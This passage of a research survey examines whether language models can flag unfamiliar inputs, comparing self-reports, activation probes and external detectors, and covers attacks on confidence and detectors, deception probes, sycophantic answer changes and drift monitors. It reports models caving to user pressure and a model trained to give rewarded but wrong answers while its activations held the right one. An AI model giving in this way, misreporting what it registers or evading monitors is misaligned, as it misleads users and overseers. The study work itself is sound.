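The probe identified invented names better than any later check on all four models. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers more consistently, but the best methods scored too closely on that task to rank with confidence. Two of the probe's scores for predicting wrong answers are also unreliable. One comes from Qwen3 14B, which answered mostly correctly about only seven of the 240 real names. The other is Gemma-4-12B's score of 0.409, which arose because the judge usually marked an abstention as correct and Gemma abstained mostly on unfamiliar names.

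The model's own word can be scored on the same names by counting each abstention as a warning that the name is invented. The AUROC of a yes-or-no warning is (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) ÷ 2. Gemma-4-12B abstained in 246 of 400 answers about invented names and 533 of 1,200 about real ones, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.615 − 0.444) ÷ 2, or about 0.59. The other three models never abstained, so their AUROC is 0.5.

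This calculation puts Gemma at a disadvantage, because it counts an abstention about an obscure real person as a false alarm even if the model had no information about that person, whereas the probe had been trained to make this distinction. The other three models never abstained, so changing the scoring could not improve their results.

The probe can also be used earlier than semantic entropy, which requires five complete answers and another model to compare them. A system can use the probe's score to send a question to a search engine before the model writes anything. Brzezinka ranked the names by each score and calculated the average error rate as the system answered more of them, starting with the safest. On Bielik 11B, which was wrong about 84% of the names overall, the average was 70% with either method. The probe was therefore as useful as semantic entropy for that model and took less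 computation, though neither made the model safe to rely on.

### An external detector that has seen the list

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) directly compares an external detector with a model's confidence. The paper's system adds a separate memory to a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, and uses it to store users' explanations of new concepts. For each later question, the detector finds the most similar stored item and gives a higher novelty score if the match is poor.

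In each of eight draws, Mouchon took 15 concepts that the system had been taught and 15 that it had not, from a mixture of people, places, technical items and invented terms. Three scores then had to separate the two groups:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| External detector | 0.966 |
| Model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 0.618 |
| Probability of "yes, I know" rather than "no" | 0.292 |

Stated confidence fell to 0.51 when the model sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most probable one. Mouchon concludes that a model cannot be trusted to flag its own ignorance and that a separate detector should make the decision.

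The comparison is not a fair test of that conclusion. A concept counts as "known" here if it was in the memory, which the detector searches, but the model's confidence also depends on what it learned in training. If a famous mountain was among the untaught concepts, high confidence would be justified, but the test would count it as an error. Low confidence about an invented term would also count as an error if the term was among the taught concepts.

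The score of 0.292 suggests that something like this happened. It means that the model was usually more confident about the untaught concepts. Mouchon attributes the score to the model claiming to know invented concepts as confidently as real ones, but equal confidence would give a score of about 0.5. Reversing the ranking would score 0.708, better than stated confidence, so the two groups probably differed in some way unrelated to what the system had been taught.

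The samples were also small, with 15 concepts in each group, so one misranked concept can change a draw's AUROC by up to 0.067. The published margin of error, ±0.024, comes from repeated draws and doesn't measure how much the result would vary with a different pool of concepts.

In a separate test with images, both the model alone and the full system always declined to name an unknown object. The experiment is good evidence that a search can reliably determine whether an item is on a list. To compare the detector with self-report, Mouchon would need concepts known to be in or absent from the model's training data, and a reference set that represented that data.

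### Trained probes and untrained words

Probes have an advantage because researchers train them on labelled examples but usually don't train the model's verbal reports in the same way. Yax and colleagues note this about their own results, in which a trained probe predicted accuracy far better than the stated confidence of models that hadn't been trained to report it. The two methods also differed in format, so the gap does not show how much a model could report if trained to do so.

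A model built for forecasting can also be overconfident in the probabilities it states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the probabilities that a small forecasting model gave for its own answers with a probe's estimates. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the stated probabilities and 4.4 points for the probe.

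The probe was still better calibrated on questions from two news sources outside the reference set. On one of them, Al Jazeera, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.587). This test measured errors rather than familiarity, but stated confidence became less informative on unfamiliar material, where a warning is most needed.

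### Could an outsider have given the same warning?

A model's statement that it does not know an obscure Polish athlete may reflect a gap in its own memory. It may also reflect a judgement anyone could make, that few people have heard of the athlete. Researchers use the term privileged access for information about a model's state that is available to the model but not to an outside observer. A self-report made without privileged access can still be useful, but another model could supply the same warning, and the report would be least reliable when the model's knowledge is unusual. Bielik 11B has far more knowledge of Polish celebrities than Qwen3 14B, so self-reports based on a general sense of who is obscure would be inaccurate for at least one of them.

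In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether they could answer questions from six public benchmarks, in most cases without some helpful context, and then tested whether they could. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer.

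Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it could not, the first was barely more likely to get it right, and the difference disappeared once they allowed for the models' overall accuracy. Claude's judgments predicted Gemini's performance as well as they predicted Claude's own. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models worked out the problem before saying whether they could solve it.

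The models wrote out their reasoning before giving yes-or-no judgments. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier using surface features of this text predicted success better than the judgments did. A model's reasoning can therefore contain doubt that its final judgment leaves out.

Training a model to judge its own answers does not necessarily give it an advantage over other models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Its predictions were 77.6% accurate, compared with 78.2% for Qwen2.5 72B trained on the same task. After training on the past results of eight models, the much smaller Qwen3 8B predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama's own confidence did. A record of past successes and failures helped most, and an outsider can collect one.

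Similar results hold for images. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained models on their own results and tested them on new kinds of task. The models learned roughly how well they did overall, but not which tasks were especially hard for them. Other models' average accuracy correctly predicted which of two kinds of task was easier in 94 to 98% of pairs.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's activations for the same questions. Across full sets of factual questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so either model's activations would work. This agreement could hide a small amount of information that is found only in the model's own activations.

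When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This makes sense if the private information concerns which facts a particular model has retained. It is the best evidence here that a familiarity signal can contain information an outsider lacks, but the evidence comes from activations, and the models' words may not reflect that information.

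### Letting models delegate questions

When a model says how confident it is, it may be repeating what it learned from human writing about how a modest or confident person would talk. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by testing what models did instead of what they said about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has done on earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it would have got wrong.

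Ackerman had already recorded each model's answers to the same questions. Many of the models were more likely to delegate questions they had previously got wrong, even after Ackerman controlled for clues such as topic, question length and, where possible, the model's estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. The highest correlation between delegating a question and having got it wrong was 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The highest correlation between delegating and the spread of a model's probabilities over the possible answers was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

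The models also followed misleading clues, which made up nearly 30% of the clues that significantly predicted delegation. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

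Ackerman's earlier report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, illustrates how a model can have a useful signal and still make poor decisions. Eight of 11 models were more accurate when they could delegate multiple-choice science questions, but only two were more accurate when they could delegate short factual questions, which are closer to questions about unfamiliar names. The correlation between delegating and not knowing the answer was similar for both kinds of question, but some models lost the benefit by delegating too often or too rarely.

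A second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked it to choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. The score allows for answers that change anyway when the wording changes:

score = (change rate − change rate with neutral wording) ÷ (1 − change rate with neutral wording)

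If a model changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% under neutral wording, it scores 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that simpler strategies, such as choosing at random, could not explain.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

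The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (2024). Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. The first model was more accurate, which suggests that it used information that was not in the data.

Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. The two results are compatible because only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behaviour.

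Experiments in 2026 have not settled the question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which tested twelve models from six laboratories, concludes that models' statements about themselves are generic.

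*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its later behaviour more than an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Reasoning models might have had an advantage because they could refer to their own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, showed the effect too. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the overall evidence as mixed.

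Even if a model has an advantage in predicting itself, it may not be monitoring its own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models predict themselves well because they can use their own learned concepts, without necessarily being aware of how they process a question. A model asked what it would say might start working out the answer.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a stricter standard, under which introspection requires both privileged access and a representation of the model's own internal state that is separate from the processing that produces its answers. In one earlier test, models had appeared to predict labels derived from their own activations, but Singh and colleagues found that a classifier given only the input did just as well.

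Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had altered their activations. They used four open models and added a condition in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. The models often reported altered activations here too. They seemed to detect that something was unusual but not what had caused it.

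That more limited ability could be enough to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because a model can warn a user that a name is strange without representing its own memory. But the warning would be hard to interpret if the model reacted the same way to a rare name, a spelling mistake and an odd instruction.

### Different models, different evidence

Strong self-report results come mainly from frontier models, while most probe results come from small open ones. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), the score for how well confidence matched accuracy was 0.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.89 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.66 for the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. A model that is usually right may score well on such a test just by being confident, so greater knowledge could explain part of the difference. But *AA-Omniscience* showed that some current frontier models usually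 admit it when they don't know the answer.

Bielik's near-total failure to abstain is therefore a poor guide to whether a frontier model would abstain, and its probe scores may not apply to frontier models either. Normally only a frontier model's developer can read its activations, so outside researchers cannot check whether a probe would still add much information beyond the model's own answers. The table compares the three sources on the evidence so far.

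| Source | Access needed | Reference data | What it detects | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Ordinary use of the model | None | Some gaps in knowledge, often inferred from dates or from how obscure a topic seems | The model answers anyway, or abstains when it knows the answer |
| Probe | The model's activations | Labelled familiar and unfamiliar examples | Unfamiliar names, before the model answers | It misses false claims about familiar names and may respond to spelling |
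| External detector | The input, and sometimes the model's probabilities or activations | Examples of familiar inputs | Inputs unlike those examples | The examples may not represent what the model was trained on |

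## Do a model's warnings survive deliberate attack and gradual drift?

Most tests of warnings use ordinary inputs that researchers collected all at once. In everyday use, some people choose inputs that mislead the model or its detector, and inputs may also change slowly as products, events and users change. An attack makes the warning wrong on particular inputs. Drift can go unnoticed even when each warning is about as accurate as before, because people can see the change only by comparing many inputs over time.

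### Small changes in wording

If a model's stated confidence reflected how well it knew something, rewording a question without changing its meaning should have little effect on it. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested this in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* by searching automatically for small changes, such as typos and synonyms, that lowered a model's stated confidence. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, with three sets of questions.

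One kind of word-level change lowered stated confidence on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 percentage points on those questions. It also changed 42% of the originally correct answers. In a smaller test with GPT-4o, it lowered confidence on 37.9% of questions, by an average of 11.1 points, and changed 13.3% of the correct answers.

In these searches, Obadinma and Zhu looked only for attacks that lower a model's confidence. With unfamiliar inputs, higher confidence is the more dangerous error, because it would hide a gap in the model's knowledge. They did not test attacks that raise confidence, but expect them to have less effect because the models are already highly confident most of the time.

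In another experiment, more relevant to unfamiliar inputs, they removed words from each question one by one, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average stated confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. A model that noticed it no longer had a meaningful question should have become far less confident. Stated confidence therefore does not reliably track changes in a question's meaning.

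The defences tested against these attacks worked poorly. Two of them alter each prompt before it reaches the model, by paraphrasing it or making random edits. With Llama 3 8B, neither did much to stop the attacks, but paraphrasing changed the stated confidence on 34 to 92% of ordinary prompts, and random edits changed it on 72 to 100%. A filter that rejects text with high perplexity usually let most of the misleading prompts through.

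### Pushback from the user

A user can also change a model's confidence just by disagreeing with it. Researchers often measure the effect with the expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy. They sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 45% of them right. Its confidence is too high by 20 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second, so its calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percentage points.

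Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models trivia questions and then tried to persuade them, in a follow-up message, to change their answers. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, before and after that message. The "calibrator" is a small network that the researchers trained to estimate confidence from the model's activations at each turn of a conversation.

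| Model | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after | Calibrator, before | Calibrator, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 58.2 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.4 | 30.9 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Persuasion made stated confidence less accurate for all three models, and confidence based on the probability of the answer's tokens also became less accurate. Llama had switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in an average of 23.7% of the conversations in which its token-based confidence rose.

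The calibrator stayed accurate, but it needs access to the model's activations and must be trained on conversations with known answers. It may work less well against kinds of pressure that those conversations did not include.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined which part of a user's message has this effect. Qwen2.5 7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user simply asked again, it changed five of the correct answers to wrong ones. When the user said the answer seemed wrong but offered no alternative, it abandoned 71 of the 119. It abandoned 77 when the user stated a wrong answer without saying that the model's answer was wrong.

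Tran also compared four signals on the same conversations. The table shows how well each ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, before and after the user argued for a wrong answer.

| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe trained on first answers | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is true | 0.852 | 0.862 |

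A single user message made the probe much less useful. On this model, the probe's score tended to rise when the model repeated a wrong answer, so the score seemed to track whether the model kept its answer rather than whether the answer was correct. That explanation held up on new questions for Qwen2.5 7B and, after some data cleaning, for Llama 3 8B, but not for four other models.

The model's calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.38, but this improvement is less encouraging than it looks because the model's stated confidence was far too low both times. It averaged 28% when accuracy was 59%, and 10% when accuracy was 44%. Zhang, Li and colleagues, however, found that calibration error rose for the same model on questions from the same collection. The effect of pressure on self-report therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask for confidence and how they apply the pressure.

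Giving the model permission to abstain helped, but it also led the model to abstain on many questions it had answered correctly. Tran took 81 questions that the model had answered wrongly, both at first and when the user asked again, and told it that it could abstain if it was not confident. It abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly twice. As a yes-or-no warning, this has an AUROC of (1 + 0.94 − 0.62) ÷ 2, or 0.66.

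All these questions had real answers. A closer test of novelty would have the user insist that an invented thing exists after the model has correctly said it does not recognise the name. Models in *PhantomBench* fabricated more when the first question assumed the thing existed, so insistence might also increase fabrication.

### Unfamiliar inputs made to look normal

Most research on attacking OOD detectors uses images, where changes too small for a person to see can greatly alter a detector's score. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tested ODIN, a detector based on a classifier's confidence, with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. In one test, ODIN also accepted 97.4% of the unfamiliar images that researchers had optimised to score as familiar.

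Attacks can also make familiar inputs look unfamiliar. The resulting false alarms might lead a system to turn away legitimate users. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that common detectors were vulnerable to both this attack and its reverse. They restored much of the lost performance by training on altered examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images.

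Pretraining on more data did not protect detectors from attack. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, showed that small changes to an input could easily reverse the decisions of the strongest detectors of the time, including those that used Mahalanobis distance. Combining several detectors helped, as did using relative Mahalanobis distance, which takes an input's distance to a familiar class and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole. This focuses the score on what distinguishes the familiar classes.

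Training against attacks makes detectors more robust, but not reliably so. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, report that earlier defences performed poorly and sometimes did worse than chance. They used an image generator to create unfamiliar examples close to the familiar ones, then trained a detector on altered versions of both. Under attack, its AUROC was up to 50% higher than that of existing methods, and it remained competitive on unaltered images.

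The choice of unfamiliar training examples matters here too. Suppose familiar inputs cluster around 0 on a line and all the unfamiliar training examples lie near 10. The detector can separate them by flagging everything above 5, but it will then accept an input at −10. Mirzaei and colleagues prove a similar result in more dimensions. If the unfamiliar training examples all lie in one direction from the familiar inputs, the worst-case error is 50%, no better than guessing. If they surround the familiar inputs at the right distance and each group is tightly clustered, the error can fall to zero.

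Robust training can also reduce performance on ordinary inputs. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) describes this trade-off and adds a term to the training objective to reduce it. Its detector's AUROC was on average 0.03 higher than the next best method's on unaltered images and 0.07 higher under attack. The detector still needs examples of unfamiliar images for training, which many systems do not have.

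These figures do not carry over directly to language models, because replacing a word is a much bigger change than slightly altering a pixel's shade, and a reader can see it. But the weakness is not specific to images. A detector applies a fixed rule, and someone who can choose the input may find one that the rule misjudges. Internal monitors can have the same weakness.

### Probes have a reference set too

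A probe can fail without being attacked, because it may work poorly on examples of a different kind from those it was trained on. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B. Their probes tested whether the model was being deceptive, whether a situation was high-stakes, and whether the model was telling users what they wanted to hear. None tested whether an input was familiar, but the way they failed is relevant to probes that do.

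For deception, the researchers took 306 true facts and placed each one once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They trained five probes to distinguish the two cases using the activations on the fact itself. On new facts in the same format, three of the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 and the other two scored 0.996 and 0.948.

The best probe scored only 0.722 on two other collections combined. The smaller collection had 54 examples, and the best probe there scored 0.992. It resembled the training data in that the answers were worded the same in honest and deceptive cases. The larger collection had 742 examples, and no probe scored above 0.706 on it. In those examples, the model played characters with a reason to lie, and the answers differed between honest and deceptive cases.

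The scores on familiar examples were also a poor guide for choosing a probe. The probe that scored 0.996 on new facts in the training format had the lowest combined score on the other collections, 0.571. The probe that scored 0.948 had the second highest, 0.696.

The loss was smaller for some properties. The best probes for detecting high-stakes situations dropped from a score of 0.996 to 0.774 when the researchers moved from synthetic requests to real conversations. The best probes for detecting when a model tells users what they want to hear dropped from 0.976 to 0.879 when the subject changed to arithmetic but the format stayed the same. Model size may also matter. Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier deception probe, trained on a model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.964 on the role-playing examples.

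Familiarity probes are meant to flag inputs unlike the model's training data, but many of those inputs will also be unlike the examples used to train the probe. A probe trained on famous and invented athletes might therefore be least reliable on a new kind of task, where a warning could be most useful. Testing the probe on more athletes would not reveal this weakness.

### Why one conversation cannot reveal a trend

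Gradual drift is a problem even if nobody intends to mislead the system. Suppose 1% of conversations with a company's assistant mention products launched after the model was trained, and six months later 10% do. The model may recognise that one product is unfamiliar, but unless the software gives it a memory of earlier conversations, it cannot tell that such conversations have become ten times as common.

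Software outside the model can keep that record, but checking each input against a fixed threshold is a poor way to find a small shift. Suppose a detector's scores on ordinary inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector raises an alarm above 3. About one ordinary input in 740 will trigger an alarm. If every score then rises by 0.3, about one in 290 will. More than 99.6% of inputs still pass, and the few extra alarms are easy to dismiss as chance.

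Averaging makes the same shift much easier to detect. The average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a rise of 0.3 is three standard deviations. But the monitor has to wait for 100 inputs, and nobody knows in advance how many to average.

### Adding up small shifts

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids choosing a fixed number of inputs. It keeps a running total, S, and updates it after each one:

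S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is how far the new score lies above its normal average, and k is an allowance for small variations. The total S starts at 0 and cannot fall below it, so a long run of normal inputs cannot offset later high scores and hide a change. The test raises an alarm when S passes a chosen limit.

Suppose each new score is 0.3 above normal, k is 0.1 and the limit is 1.5. Each input then adds 0.2 to S, which reaches 1.4 after seven inputs. The eighth brings it to 1.6 and triggers the alarm. A rule that flagged only single scores more than 1.5 above normal would not flag any of these inputs.

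Real scores vary much more than this, so the limit usually has to be higher. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this kind of test to the tokens within a single answer. It measures the average run length, which is the average number of normal tokens before a false alarm, and the detection delay, which is the number of tokens between the change and the alarm. An average run length of 100 corresponds to a false alarm rate of 1% per token.

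*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses CUSUM, a change-detection method, to look for suspicious passages in prompts, based on how uncertain the model is about each token. Neighbouring tokens depend heavily on one another, and the uncertainty score is only a rough sign of change, so CUSUM's usual mathematical guarantees do not apply and the formula alone does not ensure any particular false alarm rate. The detector needs a sample of ordinary prompts to set its alarm threshold, and may need a new sample when ordinary prompts change.

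### Limiting false alarms over time

Other sequential tests have a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Suppose a detector normally flags 5% of conversations as unfamiliar, and a monitor tests for a rise to 10%. The monitor starts with a value of 1. Each flagged conversation multiplies the value by 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947.

If the rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the value has no tendency to grow. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits how often it can become large by luck:

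probability that the value ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

If the alarm is set to go off when the value reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. The value typically reaches 20 after about 145 conversations if the true rate rises to 10% at the start, and after about 31 if it rises to 20%.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) monitors safety failures using a version of this test that covers many possible new rates at once. Its guarantee holds even when the observations are not independent, as long as the chance of a flag never exceeds the normal rate, whatever happened before. A news story that leads many users to ask about the same new name would break this condition for a day or two, and the monitor might then raise an alarm about a real but temporary change.

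A monitor that has run for a long time can also react slowly. After 1,000 normal conversations, the value in the example would typically be below one ten-millionth. If the rate then rose to 10%, the value would take roughly 950 conversations to reach 20, instead of the 145 it would take with a new monitor.

*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) deals with this by starting a new value at every observation and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the limit. Taking logarithms turns this into a form of CUSUM. The guarantee is weaker, because with so many chances to reach the limit, a false alarm is almost certain eventually. The test can control only the average time before one occurs.

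*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) recommends limiting the probability of any false alarm when one would be very costly, and using the average time until a false alarm when occasional ones are tolerable. It warns that the average alone can be misleading. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm on the first input half the time and on the 1,999th otherwise has an average of 1,000 inputs, but few people would want to use it.

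### When the reference set changes

All these tests compare inputs with a reference set of normal ones, but what is normal can change for harmless reasons. If the reference set stays fixed, false alarms increase as ordinary inputs drift away from it. Updating the set with recent inputs avoids these alarms, but the monitor may then also fail to flag drift that should raise a warning.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) demonstrated both problems in a simulation. Five AI agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of these changed over time. A monitor with a fixed reference period raised repeated alarms as the agents learned the new answers, while one that used only the latest 200 steps as its reference raised few.

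However, they prove that a monitor of this second kind can detect a lasting shift only until its reference period consists entirely of shifted observations. After that, alarms are no more common than before the shift. The same applies to CUSUM if it defines normal from recent data. It keeps only the total it accumulated while the shift was entering the reference period.

A slow enough change may never trigger an alarm. Suppose the average score rises by 0.001 with each input and the reference is the average of the last 200 scores. That average lags by about 100 inputs, so a new score is typically 0.1 above it. With k set to 0.1, CUSUM adds almost nothing to its running total on average. Yet after 3,000 inputs the scores have risen by 3, enough to put a typical input at the alarm threshold in the earlier bell-curve example.

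Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore every legitimate change and detect every harmful one. Their experiments study how groups of agents behave, but the argument about reference periods applies equally to familiarity scores. A practical compromise is to keep the original reference set alongside a recent one. Comparing new inputs with the recent set can reveal sudden changes, and occasionally comparing them with the original set shows how far the inputs have moved in total, though someone still has to decide whether that movement matters.

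Replacing a model can immediately make its reference set out of date. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), researchers replaced a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters with a 0.5-billion-parameter version. The target was for the system to miss the right answer no more than 10% of the time. It missed 9.9% of the time when they set its threshold using fresh scores from the new model, but 16.4% when they used the old model's scores. A familiarity detector that reads a model's activations would need similar recalibration after every update.

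### Drift within a long conversation

Within one conversation, the model can read earlier messages, so it could in principle notice a trend. Experiments on long conversations mostly test whether the model gives in to pressure, and they suggest that the important change often happens in a single step. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) had users push eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, towards a particular answer. Of the 2,453 conversations in which a model ended up adopting that answer, 84.0% took a single push, and in only 6.6% did the model hold out until the third.

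Asking again did little to correct errors either. Tran kept asking Qwen2.5 7B to reconsider the 81 answers it had already got wrong twice. By the tenth turn, it had corrected three.

Longer conversations can also look like drift. In Tran's tests, Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell by 10 percentage points after the user repeated the question, although its accuracy hardly changed. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more confident after the same message. A monitor that tracks stated confidence could therefore raise a false alarm about Qwen2.5 when conversations get longer, and with Phi-4 it could miss a real increase in unfamiliar questions.

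None of these experiments tests whether a model reports that its inputs are gradually becoming less familiar. Researchers could test this directly with Olmo 3, because its training data is public. They could ask it 100 questions about different people, starting with names that occur tens of thousands of times in that data, moving to rarer ones and ending with invented names. After each question, the model would rate how familiar the name was. Every ten questions, it would also say whether the names had become less familiar.

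The main comparison would be with the same questions in random order. If the model judged each name separately, its ratings would be the same in both orders. If its earlier answers influenced it, then in the gradual version it might keep claiming to recognise names that it would reject in the random one. A conversation of the same length with only famous names would measure the effect of length alone.

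Researchers could then repeat the test with each question in a new conversation and apply CUSUM to the model's ratings, a probe's scores and an external detector's scores. They would set each limit to give the same average time before a false alarm, then compare how many questions it takes for each signal to reveal the change. The signal that takes the fewest would give the earliest warning.

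## Can training make a model report the unfamiliarity it registers?

Many models, such as Bielik, have an internal signal that tracks how familiar an input is, but their replies don't reflect it. One likely reason is that training rewards models for answering. When developers change the rewards, models abstain more often, but not always on the right questions, especially when the questions differ from those used in training.

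### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.2 points on average and abstaining scores 0. However small the chance, guessing is never worse than abstaining. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess, even about a name that its activations mark as unfamiliar.

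If each error costs one point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better. To make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t, the test needs

penalty for an error = t ÷ (1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9 points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions so that a model can adjust its caution to each test. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The test by Jackson and colleagues deducts a point for each error, and the best scores on it were much higher in 2026 than in 2025.

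Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Pretraining also produces guesses before any test is involved. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data.

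Developers may not reward the behaviour that scores best according to the argument. Evidence from models saved partway through training is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that post-training as a whole made the Tulu models abstain more often when they should, except on questions with missing context. They also found that the reinforcement learning stage reduced abstention. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B for biographies of 500 people. It declined 9 requests after learning to imitate example replies, 200 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 229 after reinforcement learning.

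### A correct answer that the model stops giving

Rewards can change what a model says without erasing what it has worked out. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. Answering "yes" earned a guaranteed reward, even without a proof, while "no" earned a reward only if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow.

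When the guaranteed reward for "yes" was clearly larger than the average reward for "no", the model learned to say "yes" in most cases where the right answer was "no". But a linear probe fitted before this training could still read the right answer from the model's activations. The probe tested logic rather than familiarity, but a model could presumably ignore a familiarity signal in the same way.

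Some training may only have to change how a model uses uncertainty it already registers. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training Qwen3 models for ten steps on a single unanswerable problem changed when they abstain. One problem cannot teach a model the limits of its knowledge, so the training must have made the models either more responsive to their uncertainty or more likely to abstain in general.

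### Teaching a model to predict whether it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to train self-knowledge in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded how often it was correct. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict this success rate from the question alone.

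The table gives a 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC for separating questions it usually answered correctly from the rest. The second version also trained on arithmetic, Python and story completion, but neither trained on school maths problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
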